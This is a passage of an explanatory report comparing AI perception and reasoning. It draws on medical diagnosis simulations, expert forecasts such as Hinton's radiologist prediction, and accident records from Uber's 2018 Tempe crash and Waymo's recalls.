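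UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that reference materials may explain part of the doctors' higher score in 2026, but that the newer comparison still had no specialists or teams. It also reports that GPT-5, given only a short prompt, scored 78.9 per cent on the published cases at about 8,400 dollars per case. Adding the panel raised the score by about 4 percentage points and saved about 3,000 dollars. On the emergency cases, the panel made no significant difference to accuracy or cost.

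Inc. Russia's *Новости*, a business news page, gives figures for the newer GPT-5.5. The panel raised the model's score on the published cases from 72 to almost 87 per cent, but on the emergency cases it scored about 85 per cent with or without the panel. Most of the ability therefore comes from the underlying language model, and the panel helps mainly on unusual cases and with weaker models.

These scores also show roughly how fast AI diagnosis is improving. On an earlier set of 70 published cases, GPT-4 gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 72.9 per cent and o1-preview in 88.6 per cent. In Microsoft's stepwise test, by contrast, models without the panel hardly improved. In 2025 o3 scored 78.6 per cent, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 later scored 78.9 and 72 per cent. The two versions of Microsoft's study may differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence of a plateau, but it doesn't suggest that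 diagnosis from text is still improving quickly on such cases.

### Simulated patients

The published cases were chosen because they are rare or instructive. None of the patients is healthy, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who had none. The emergency cases are more ordinary, but they include only admitted patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. They also leave out people who went straight to intensive care, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*.

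Some of the reference diagnoses may be wrong. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases and corrected the diagnosis in 13, or 18 per cent. If the other records had the same error rate, a perfect diagnostician would score only about 82 per cent on them. GPT-5.5 scored 85 per cent, so either the reviewed cases had unusually many errors or the model sometimes gave the same wrong diagnosis as the record.

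The gatekeeper is another source of doubt. When a system orders a test that the patient never had, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result that fits the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as potentially problematic and judged that none gave away the diagnosis. But the generated results are probably less ambiguous than real ones. The gatekeeper also answers every specific question accurately from the file, whereas a real patient might deny, for example, drinking hand sanitiser.

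Another simulation shows how much the comparison depends on the cases and the doctors. MIRA, a system developed in Dresden and Heidelberg, worked through records from MIMIC-IV, the database that also supplied Microsoft's emergency cases. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that MIRA diagnosed 87.8 per cent of 311 of these cases correctly, compared with 78.1 per cent for four experienced specialists. MIRA's lead was about 10 points, while the lead in Microsoft's test was 33. MIRA's cases came from only eight disease categories, which probably made them easier for the doctors. MIMIC-IV also comes from Beth Israel Deaconess, so all three emergency tests used patients from the same hospital.

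### Changes in wording

A system that reasons from the findings should reach the same diagnosis however the patient describes them. The MIRA researchers tested this by having the simulated patients speak only German or French, or act very anxious, and the system's performance held steady. In ClinEdge, by contrast, changing a question from free-answer to multiple-choice often changed whether a chatbot passed.

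The two results are compatible because only ClinEdge changed the task. Neither test changed the medical facts. A stricter test would remove or reverse one decisive finding and check whether the diagnosis changed, much as the image-swapping experiments did for X-rays.

### From records to clinics

Studies of Google's system AMIE have come closest to showing how such systems perform when a real patient supplies the information. In October 2026, Google and Beth Israel Deaconess published a study in *The Lancet* of AMIE in real urgent-care visits, with doctors watching the conversations live. Inc. Russia describes this design but gives no results. In an earlier simulation, actors played patients in a text chat, and specialists rated AMIE's overall plan appropriate at 95 per cent of first visits, compared with 72 per cent for primary care physicians.

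Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital. Patients who consent will use MAI-DxO alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. The study should show whether the system can collect a usable history from someone who is ill, frightened or vague, but it won't show whether the system helps patients recover, because the doctors will still decide the treatment.

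### Whether reading notes counts as interpretation

Someone who expects machine reading to advance fastest could reply that a patient's record is also clinical data. Going from "heart rate 118, left calf swollen" to a suspected clot is interpretation. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers on the Boston study, told KIOS his main conclusion was that the model worked with the messy data of a real emergency department. He thought it would probably do less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

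These studies test interpretation, and they show that general-purpose models are good at it when the findings are given as text. But they can't show that interpretation is advancing faster than reasoning, because they measure both with a single score. Since the models were built for general use, their success could equally count as progress in general reasoning. Imaging reports also already contain much of a radiologist's interpretation.

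GPT-5's results show that the form of the data matters. It scored 78.9 per cent on Microsoft's published cases, far above the generalist doctors, but 30 per cent on the scans in Radiology's Last Exam, where radiologists did far better. The two tests used different cases and doctors, so the size of the gap means little. Testing a model on the same patients twice, once with the radiologists' reports and once with only the scans, would measure the effect properly.

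Until researchers do that, a doctor has more reason to trust such a system's reasoning about a record than its reading of a scan. The system is still limited to what the record contains. If nobody examined the patient's calf, the record won't show that it was swollen, and the system may leave a blood clot off a list of diagnoses that looks just as complete without it.

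## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Since 2016, researchers and professional forecasters have made predictions with specific dates about machine perception and reasoning. Enough of those dates have passed to compare the predictions with what happened.

### The Hypermind forecasts of 2021

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted what the best AI score would be on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, shared among 60 to 70 people.

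MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. Of the two visual benchmarks, Something Something v2 tests whether a system recognises actions in short videos, and Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether it can classify small photographs after an attacker has altered the pixels to fool it.

The table compares the central forecasts for June 2022 with the results. The last column shows the odds of a correct answer in the result divided by the odds in the forecast, so a perfect forecast would give 1.

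| Benchmark | Main ability | Forecast | Result | Ratio of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | Reasoning | 12.7% | 50.3% | 7.0 |
| MMLU | Knowledge and reasoning | 57.1% | 67.5% | 1.6 |
| Something Something v2 | Perception | 73.0% | 75.3% | 1.1 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Perception under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | 0.8 |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90 per cent ranges, while both visual results fell inside. More than two years before the first reasoning model, AI was already far better at mathematics than forecasters had expected, and its perception was about as good as they had expected.

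Four benchmarks can only suggest a pattern. Large language models set the records on both MATH and MMLU, so general progress in such models could have raised both scores, and the two surprises aren't fully independent. One of the two visual benchmarks tests resistance to deliberate attack, which is a special kind of perception, so only the other is an ordinary visual test. Forecasting errors also measure how far progress differed from expectations, rather than how fast it was. If forecasters expect one ability to gain 2 points and another to gain 10, and both gain 6, the two abilities have improved equally fast but the forecasters are wrong in opposite directions.

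The largest error, on the MATH benchmark, also depended on the timing of one announcement. The forecast was 12.7 per cent, and Google announced Minerva's score of 50.3 per cent on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved. The previous best score was about 7 per cent, so the forecast would have been too high if Google had waited until July.

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) no longer includes a comparison with vision and reports only the results for MATH, 69.6 per cent, and MMLU, 86.4 per cent. The 2021 forecasters had expected models to score 21 per cent on MATH by 2023 and 52 per cent by 2025. By 2025, models scored above 97 per cent on a 500-problem subset of MATH.

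People who made new forecasts after Minerva did much better. Steinhardt's July 2022 forecast slightly overestimated the next MATH score and underestimated MMLU, and the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters again greatly underestimated MMLU. In a separate tournament, superforecasters (generalists with strong records) had initially given only a 5 per cent chance that the MATH score would exceed 55 per cent in 2024, but it passed that level a year early. AI specialists in the same tournament did better, though Steinhardt thinks they were probably overconfident about extreme outcomes.

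### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, although he added that it might take ten, which would be 2026.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training people. Hinton was an expert on the subject of the prediction, but the advice also depended on hospitals, insurers and the demand for scans, which he had not studied.

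The advice was wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, cites an economist's estimate that the number of active US radiologists grew by about 10 per cent over the decade. In May 2026, 7,469 radiology posts were open, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days. At the Mayo Clinic, whose radiology department uses more than 250 AI models, the number of radiologists rose from about 260 in 2016 to over 400, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. Hospitals are also training more radiologists. Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026) gives 1,241 training posts in diagnostic radiology for 2026, 31 more than the year before, with 97.6 per cent filled.

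The supply of software grew much faster. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists reality is far more complicated* (2026) counts 25 AI radiology products on the US market in 2016. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,430 AI devices by the end of 2025, 1,094 of them for radiology. IntuitionLabs reports that the FDA's list had grown to 1,614 devices of all kinds by September 2026. Other trackers give slightly different totals, partly because the FDA compiles its list by searching for AI-related terms and doesn't claim it is complete.

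The number of devices is a poor measure of how well AI reads images. All but 54 of the 1,430 devices went through the FDA's streamlined route. Deena Mousa explains in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress) that makers of assistive software only have to match tools already on the market. Most products look for one finding in one type of scan. Products for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60 per cent of the total but cover a minority of the scans American hospitals take.

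### Two separate errors

Hinton was right about some image-reading tasks but not about the whole job. A year after his talk, researchers released CheXNet, a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists in a benchmark test. Software for screening mammograms has since passed a much harder test in the MASAI trial, although radiologists still read every image in that trial. But no system reads the full range of scans as well as a radiologist. Mousa mentions a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they leave bright streaks on the image. A radiologist who knows about the operation would be unlikely to make that mistake.

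The forecast about radiologists' jobs would have been wrong even if software had read every scan perfectly. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. If software took over all of that work, a department with 100 radiologists would still need 64 for the rest. If faster reading led doctors to order 56 per cent more scans, and the other work grew in proportion, the department would need all 100 again (64 × 1.56). Imaging use rose by a similar amount between 2000 and 2008, when hospitals were replacing film with digital images, growing by 60 per cent per 1,000 insured Americans.

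The figure of 36 per cent for time spent reading scans may be too low. A reader of Mousa's article pointed out that the study's total includes meals, teaching and hands-on procedures, which not every radiologist performs. If reading takes 60 per cent of the relevant time, the number of scans would have to rise to two and a half times its current level to keep everyone employed. In that case, Hinton's advice would have been less unreasonable if his prediction about the software had fully come true.

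Payment rules and insurance also protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. The head of New York City's public hospitals has said that AI could already replace many radiologists, but AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this. These rules would probably have kept radiologists employed whether the software was good or bad, so their employment can't settle the disagreement.

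In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (newspaper account quoted in New Savanna, 2025). That is a fair description of his prediction, but it doesn't justify his advice. The doctor in training who wrote the *New Republic* article knows people who chose other careers because of such forecasts.

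### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016 about 32 narrow tasks. For each task, respondents estimated the number of years until it had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible when a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year if it chose to.

The median answers implied that about 9 of the tasks would be feasible by February 2023. A forecasting researcher who checked them judged that 10 were, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The experts scored 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 per cent every time. When he shuffled their dates among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31,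 so the experts had some idea of which tasks would become feasible sooner.

The tasks that come closest to perception and reasoning show what they expected:

| Task | Ability | Even chance expected by about | Feasible by February 2023? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects correctly | Perception | 2021 | Yes |
| Recognise a new object after one labelled image | Perception | 2024 | No |
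| Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical person | Perception | 2026 | Yes |
| Write good Python code | Reasoning | 2026 | Yes |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | Reasoning | 2026 | No |
| Win the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | Reasoning | 2051 | No |
| Prove theorems worthy of top journals | Reasoning | 2066 | No |

The experts expected AI to manage every perception task within ten years, but the hardest reasoning tasks only after 35 to 50 years. This is one of the most direct records of the belief that perception would advance first. In early 2023 that belief still seemed right, since two of the three perception tasks were feasible but only one of the four reasoning tasks was.

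The dates forecast for mathematics now look far too late. *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster's review of her own predictions for the year, notes that several AI systems earned a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. In 2025 the gold-medal models all failed the sixth problem, usually the hardest. The olympiad is for school students, so these scores don't meet the experts' milestone, which involves the undergraduate Putnam competition, but they make 2051 hard to defend as the likely date.

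With so few tasks, a single disputed judgement can change the comparison. Another reader, scoring the list independently, counted transcription as a failure because software still fell short of the best human transcribers, although the question was only about a typical person. The Python task, writing a sorting program from a specification and a few examples, was also arguable because language models had been trained on many such programs.

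Forecasts of when a task would be "feasible" are also hard to judge, because a missed date can reflect a lack of interest in the task. The experts thought AI would probably beat people at the video game Angry Birds by 2020, but no leading laboratory seems to have tried seriously.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, and some predicted dates moved closer. The median forecast for when AI would give good answers to open-ended questions fell from ten years away to about three. But ChatGPT, released a few months later, could already do several things that respondents had predicted were about five years away. In the 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the date in the 2022 survey.

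The wording of the questions makes such shifts harder to interpret. In 2016, researchers asked how long it would take to reach an even chance of human-level AI gave a median of 40 years. Those asked for the probability within 40 years gave a median of 30 per cent, when 50 per cent would have matched the first group's answer.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people in late 2024 and early 2025 to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, describes the 421 respondents as mostly early in their careers and unusually convinced that AI would advance quickly. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

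| Benchmark | Content | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contest tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |

Forecasters did well on mathematics this time, though partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2 per cent. Predictions made before the announcement were too low on the whole, and those made after it were somewhat too high.

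OSWorld is the only one of the five that depends much on perception, and models beat the forecast by almost 13 points. Some forecasters had given low estimates because they thought the tasks needed visual skills that language models lacked. Epoch AI considers that argument overstated, since a model can do many of the tasks without looking at the screen, for instance by typing commands. OSWorld's developers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025. The result is therefore weak evidence that perception improved faster than people expected, but it differs from the Hypermind pattern, in which the large surprise was in reasoning.

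Forecasters were least accurate about revenue. Their median prediction for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. One participant wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. Hinton had made the opposite mistake, expecting AI's skill at reading medical images to change hospitals faster than it did. Neither case supports a simple rule for predicting AI use from test scores.

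### Forecasts made in 2026

The main current forecasts give dates for AI as a whole. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median date for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among its expert panel and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

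Metaculus forecasters are more optimistic, but their questions use weaker definitions. In July 2026 they expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed scenarios of fast progress, bases much of its work on METR's time horizons. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimates that these horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months, but METR measures them on software tasks.

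In these headline figures, perception is only one requirement among many and has no date of its own. A system that could not read X-rays would presumably fail to meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, because diagnostic radiology is mainly non-physical work. Metaculus's 2028 question requires, among other things, that the system learn an old video game from the screen image.

Readers can't tell from a single forecast date for general intelligence which ability the forecasters expect to lag. If reasoning reaches the required level in 2030 and perception in 2047, general intelligence arrives in 2047 at the earliest, and the same is true if the two dates are swapped.

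### A forecast question about the gap

A useful forecasting question would need a measure that applies equally to perception and reasoning. VisRes Bench offers one because it gave GPT-5 the same kinds of puzzle as photographs and as accurate text. On the simpler puzzles, the model scored 35 points lower with photographs. Organizers could ask forecasters whether, at the end of 2027, the best general-purpose model will score less than 5 percentage points lower on photographs than on accurate descriptions of them.

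The following rules would make it possible to resolve:

1. An independent group writes 1,000 new puzzles and keeps them private. It fixes the set before running any model and never removes a puzzle because models find it easy.
2. Two people independently describe each photograph, listing the objects with their colours, numbers and positions, and a third person settles any differences. None of them knows the rule behind the puzzle.
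3. The best model is the one with the highest score on the text version among those that anyone can buy access to on 31 December 2027.
4. The model gets one try at each version, in separate sessions. It may crop and enlarge the photographs but may not search the internet.
5. The question resolves as yes if the gap is below 5 points and as no otherwise. If the model scores below 90 per cent on the text version, the question is void, because weak reasoning could hide weak perception.

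Without a rule on whether models may use tools, people would argue about the answer to a forecasting question. In August 2023 a reader of Steinhardt's review pointed out that GPT-4 had scored 84.3 per cent on MATH by running code. Others replied that the score should not count because the contests that supplied the benchmark's problems ban calculators.

A thousand puzzles should be enough. Suppose the model solves 7 per cent of them only when they are presented as text and 2 per cent only when they are presented as photographs. The gap is 5 points, and its standard error is √((0.07 + 0.02 − 0.05²) / 1,000), or about 0.9 points, so the 95 per cent range is about 2 points either way. With 100 puzzles the range would be about 6 points either way, which is too wide for a 5-point threshold.

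A medical version, with scans and radiologists' reports from the same patients, would be closer to what hospitals need to know, but its gap would combine errors of perception and interpretation.

### When the gap would close, persist or reverse

The gap should close if general-purpose models see poorly mainly because developers have put less work into vision. The computer-use scores and the sudden gains in clock reading fit that assumption. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the odds of a correct answer on HumanSightBench roughly tripled. Two more threefold increases would raise the overall score from 65.6 to about 95 per cent, while counting would need three to rise from 27.5 to above 90. This extrapolates from one pair of models and from scores that allow three tries, so it shows only that a few years could be enough.

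If the cause is how vision encoders process images, the gap between perception and reasoning is more likely to persist. Even where training helps, the gains may not carry over to new images, as the experiment with artificial clocks showed. Reasoning could also continue to improve on text alone, so the gap could remain even as perception got better.

For a reversal, progress in reasoning would have to slow once developers run short of problems with checkable answers, and perception would have to keep improving, perhaps through computer graphics. A program that renders a picture of forty overlapping cups can also supply the exact count, so developers could produce unlimited correctly labelled scenes, much as game programs once produced practice positions for Go. The clock experiment is again a reason for caution, because its training images were artificial.

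Whether perception is already weaker than reasoning depends on the puzzles. Replacing the photographs with text removed most of GPT-5's errors on the simpler VisRes puzzles but only about half on the harder ones. A test designer could make reasoning look worse by complicating the rules, or perception look worse by cluttering the pictures. A forecast about the gap should therefore predict how perception and reasoning errors will change from year to year on a fixed set of puzzles.

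## Deployed systems and accident reports

After an accident involving an AI system, investigators may have a log of what the system detected, how it labelled each object and what it predicted. They can then ask whether the system failed at perception, comprehension or projection, which are Endsley's three levels of situational awareness.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), eight radars and eleven cameras. A human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

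The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and the lane to the left |
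| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, directly ahead |

The software planned to steer around the object 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency for the first time. It did not brake hard, but sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

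### How changing labels erased the path

The software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and from a goal that depended on its label. For instance, an object labelled as a vehicle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. Objects labelled as unknown had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. The woman walked steadily across the road, but the software alternately treated her as a stationary object and as a vehicle or bicycle travelling along the next lane.

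Her positions alone would have been enough to predict the collision. Based on the lane widths in the report, she walked about 30 feet between the first detection and the impact, or roughly 5.4 feet a second. A program that extended her path without using labels might have needed one second of tracking to predict that she would be in the SUV's lane when it arrived. The SUV was then almost 300 feet away and could have stopped in about 140 feet within the software's own braking limits. Real sensor data are noisier than this calculation assumes, but there was time to track her for longer and still stop.

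Detection worked well. The radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact, while the dashboard video shows her only about 2 seconds before it. Investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see considerably more than the video shows. The software labeled her incorrectly throughout, an error that falls somewhere between perception and comprehension. The wrong label was so harmful because the software didn't use her earlier positions to project her path. If it had kept them, it could have predicted her path even while classifying her as a bicycle.

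The correct label might not have been enough either. The software did not assume that pedestrians away from a crosswalk intended to cross. It could predict such a crossing from their movement only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. Uber trained its operators for people crossing mid-block, whom they occasionally encountered.

### Why the vehicle did not brake

Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the vehicle brake violently and unnecessarily. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the operator was supposed to take over. She received no alert when the delay began. If the software's maximum braking could not prevent the collision after that second, the software slowed the vehicle gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

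The recorded speeds imply that the SUV was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the delay began. To stop in that distance, it would have had to decelerate at about 8.4 metres per second squared. The software's limit was 7, but police estimated that the vehicle could reach about 9 on that road. Because brakes take time to respond, the SUV would probably still have hit her, though more slowly.

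The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had been looking down for 34 per cent of the time the vehicle was moving. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB also criticised Uber for removing a second operator from its test vehicles and for rarely checking whether the remaining one was paying attention.

Volvo's emergency braking might have saved the pedestrian, but Uber had switched it off because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a separate track test with a dummy also ended in no collision or a much slower one. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake as hard as it is allowed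 to, even when it can't avoid a collision.

### Waymo and the school buses

Eight years later, driverless taxis carry paying passengers. US law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo vehicle had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

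Waymo explained the fault two months later in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a feature that keeps cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released a version that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Cars that had stopped for a school bus then sometimes calculated that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

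The car had detected the bus and had stopped or begun to stop, so the error was in understanding the situation and predicting what would happen next. It became a traffic violation because of a rule about giving way. The fault affected 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 citations to it and reported no collisions.

Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025. The school district in Austin, Texas, later told CBS News that the company had received its twentieth citation of the school year on 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were getting on and off buses, and said that Waymo refused.

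An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause, according to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading students. The car's software did not settle whether this was a school bus with active signals, and sent the question to a remote worker in Michigan. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

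Correcting the August fault would not prevent a mistake like that one, even though the two look the same from the bus. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the correction. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA's and Waymo's statements can both be true, because the incidents may have happened over the winter and not every incident leads to a citation. The correction may also have helped even though most of the incidents came after it, because the fleet may have driven more and people were watching for violations by then.

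### Flooded roads and closed lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a still clearer case of detection without an adequate response. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The recall followed in May and covered 3,791 vehicles. As a temporary measure, Waymo restricted when and where its cars could drive if they might meet such floods, which keeps the cars away from floods but doesn't improve how the software handles them.

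Waymo announced two more recalls in November 2026, one after cars entered closed freeway lanes and the other after a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had obeyed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. California had already barred Waymo from the state's freeways because cars had driven into active construction zones, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). It is unclear from news accounts whether the cars failed to detect the lane closures or detected them and misinterpreted them.

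In the Uber crash, the August school-bus fault and the flood, the sensors registered the hazard in time but a later step failed. That fits the original expectation that machines would become better at reading sensor data than at working out what the data mean. These cases are weak evidence about chatbots, though, because lidar and radar measure distances directly, while a vision-language model has to infer them from a picture. The cases also don't show how often a driving system misses an object.

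### The safety record

Waymo's crash record suggests that driverless cars are safe, though recalls could give the opposite impression. On its safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with the number expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same cities.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
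| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Crashes with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Crashes in which any airbag opened | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo had about 3 serious crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. A count this low could easily have been somewhat higher or lower by chance. Treating it as a random count gives a 95 per cent range of about 0.6 to 8.8, and even the top of that range is about 85 per cent below the benchmark.

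These are Waymo's own figures, but it bases them on crash reports required by federal rules and publishes the data so that others can check them. The human injury figure includes an adjustment for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. The adjustment widens the gap, but without it Waymo's rate would still be 74 per cent below the human benchmark, which would be about 2.56 per million miles. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer reviewed and that some of it was done with the insurer Swiss Re.

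Waymo's reduction in injury crashes varies by crash type. The company had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 predicted by the benchmark, and 7 with pedestrians, against 93. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 crashes against a predicted 169. The totals include crashes regardless of fault, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Other vehicles also rear-ended Uber's test vehicles in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents recorded before the Tempe crash.

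*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison that found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles. The advantage has stayed about the same while the mileage has grown almost 40-fold, but the mix of cities changed, so the software may still be improving relative to people. The slow growth METR found for Tesla concerned a different system, with a driver who could intervene.

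The record leaves out the kinds of failure that led to the recent recalls. It covers only surface streets, so it can't show how safe the cars were on the freeways where they entered closed lanes. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't appear in crash figures either. Analysts quoted by Quartz also say that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. A passenger can reasonably conclude that a Waymo trip on mapped city streets carries a low risk of injury, without concluding that the software understands every scene it drives through.

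### Military warning

Armed forces also use AI to detect and track objects. The United States continues to develop the Maven Smart System, which supports sensor-data fusion, object detection, tracking and decision support, according to RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026). Detection means finding things such as vehicles or ships in the data, tracking means linking successive detections of the same object, and fusion means combining data from different sensors into one picture. Uber's software also did all three. Decision support goes further by helping a commander choose what to do.

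Dennis Phua, an incoming master's student in strategic studies at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues in the essay that such systems may speed up warning more than they speed up understanding. His example, which does not involve an AI failure, is the military exercises China held around Taiwan in May 2024, shortly after a new president took office there. Taiwan could see the ships and aircraft, but it was unclear whether they were a political signal, an attempt at coercion, a deterrent or preparation for war.

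AI can fuse and classify sensor data in seconds, but leaders still have to judge intentions, consult allies and consider how an opponent will read their response. Phua mainly argues that people need less confidence to take a precaution than to settle on an interpretation. A government that isn't sure what an exercise means may still move forces closer, because doing nothing seems riskier. The opponent may see that move as preparation for an attack and respond, and the first government then has to interpret a situation it helped create. This can happen even if the sensors are accurate and everyone acts sensibly.

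US rules on autonomous weapons require appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and NATO's AI strategy calls for reliable and explainable systems. Under both policies, a reliable warning could still put a responsible human under pressure to take visible action too soon.

### Whether better detection gives leaders more time

The opposing view is that better detection gives leaders more time to decide. If missiles would arrive 30 minutes after launch and officers need 10 minutes to detect and confirm them, leaders have 20 minutes left. If AI cuts detection and confirmation to 2 minutes, they have 28. RSIS concedes that early warning can reduce surprise and give commanders more options, and that delay could be dangerous in some crises.

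Which side is right probably depends on whether the threat arrives at a fixed time. A missile in flight does, so detecting it earlier gives leaders more time to think, provided that they don't use all of it to prepare retaliation. A military exercise has no such deadline. Detecting its first movements a day sooner gives leaders an extra day, but they start that day with less evidence about what the movements mean. If they feel obliged to respond to each warning as it arrives, faster detection leads them to respond earlier and on weaker evidence.

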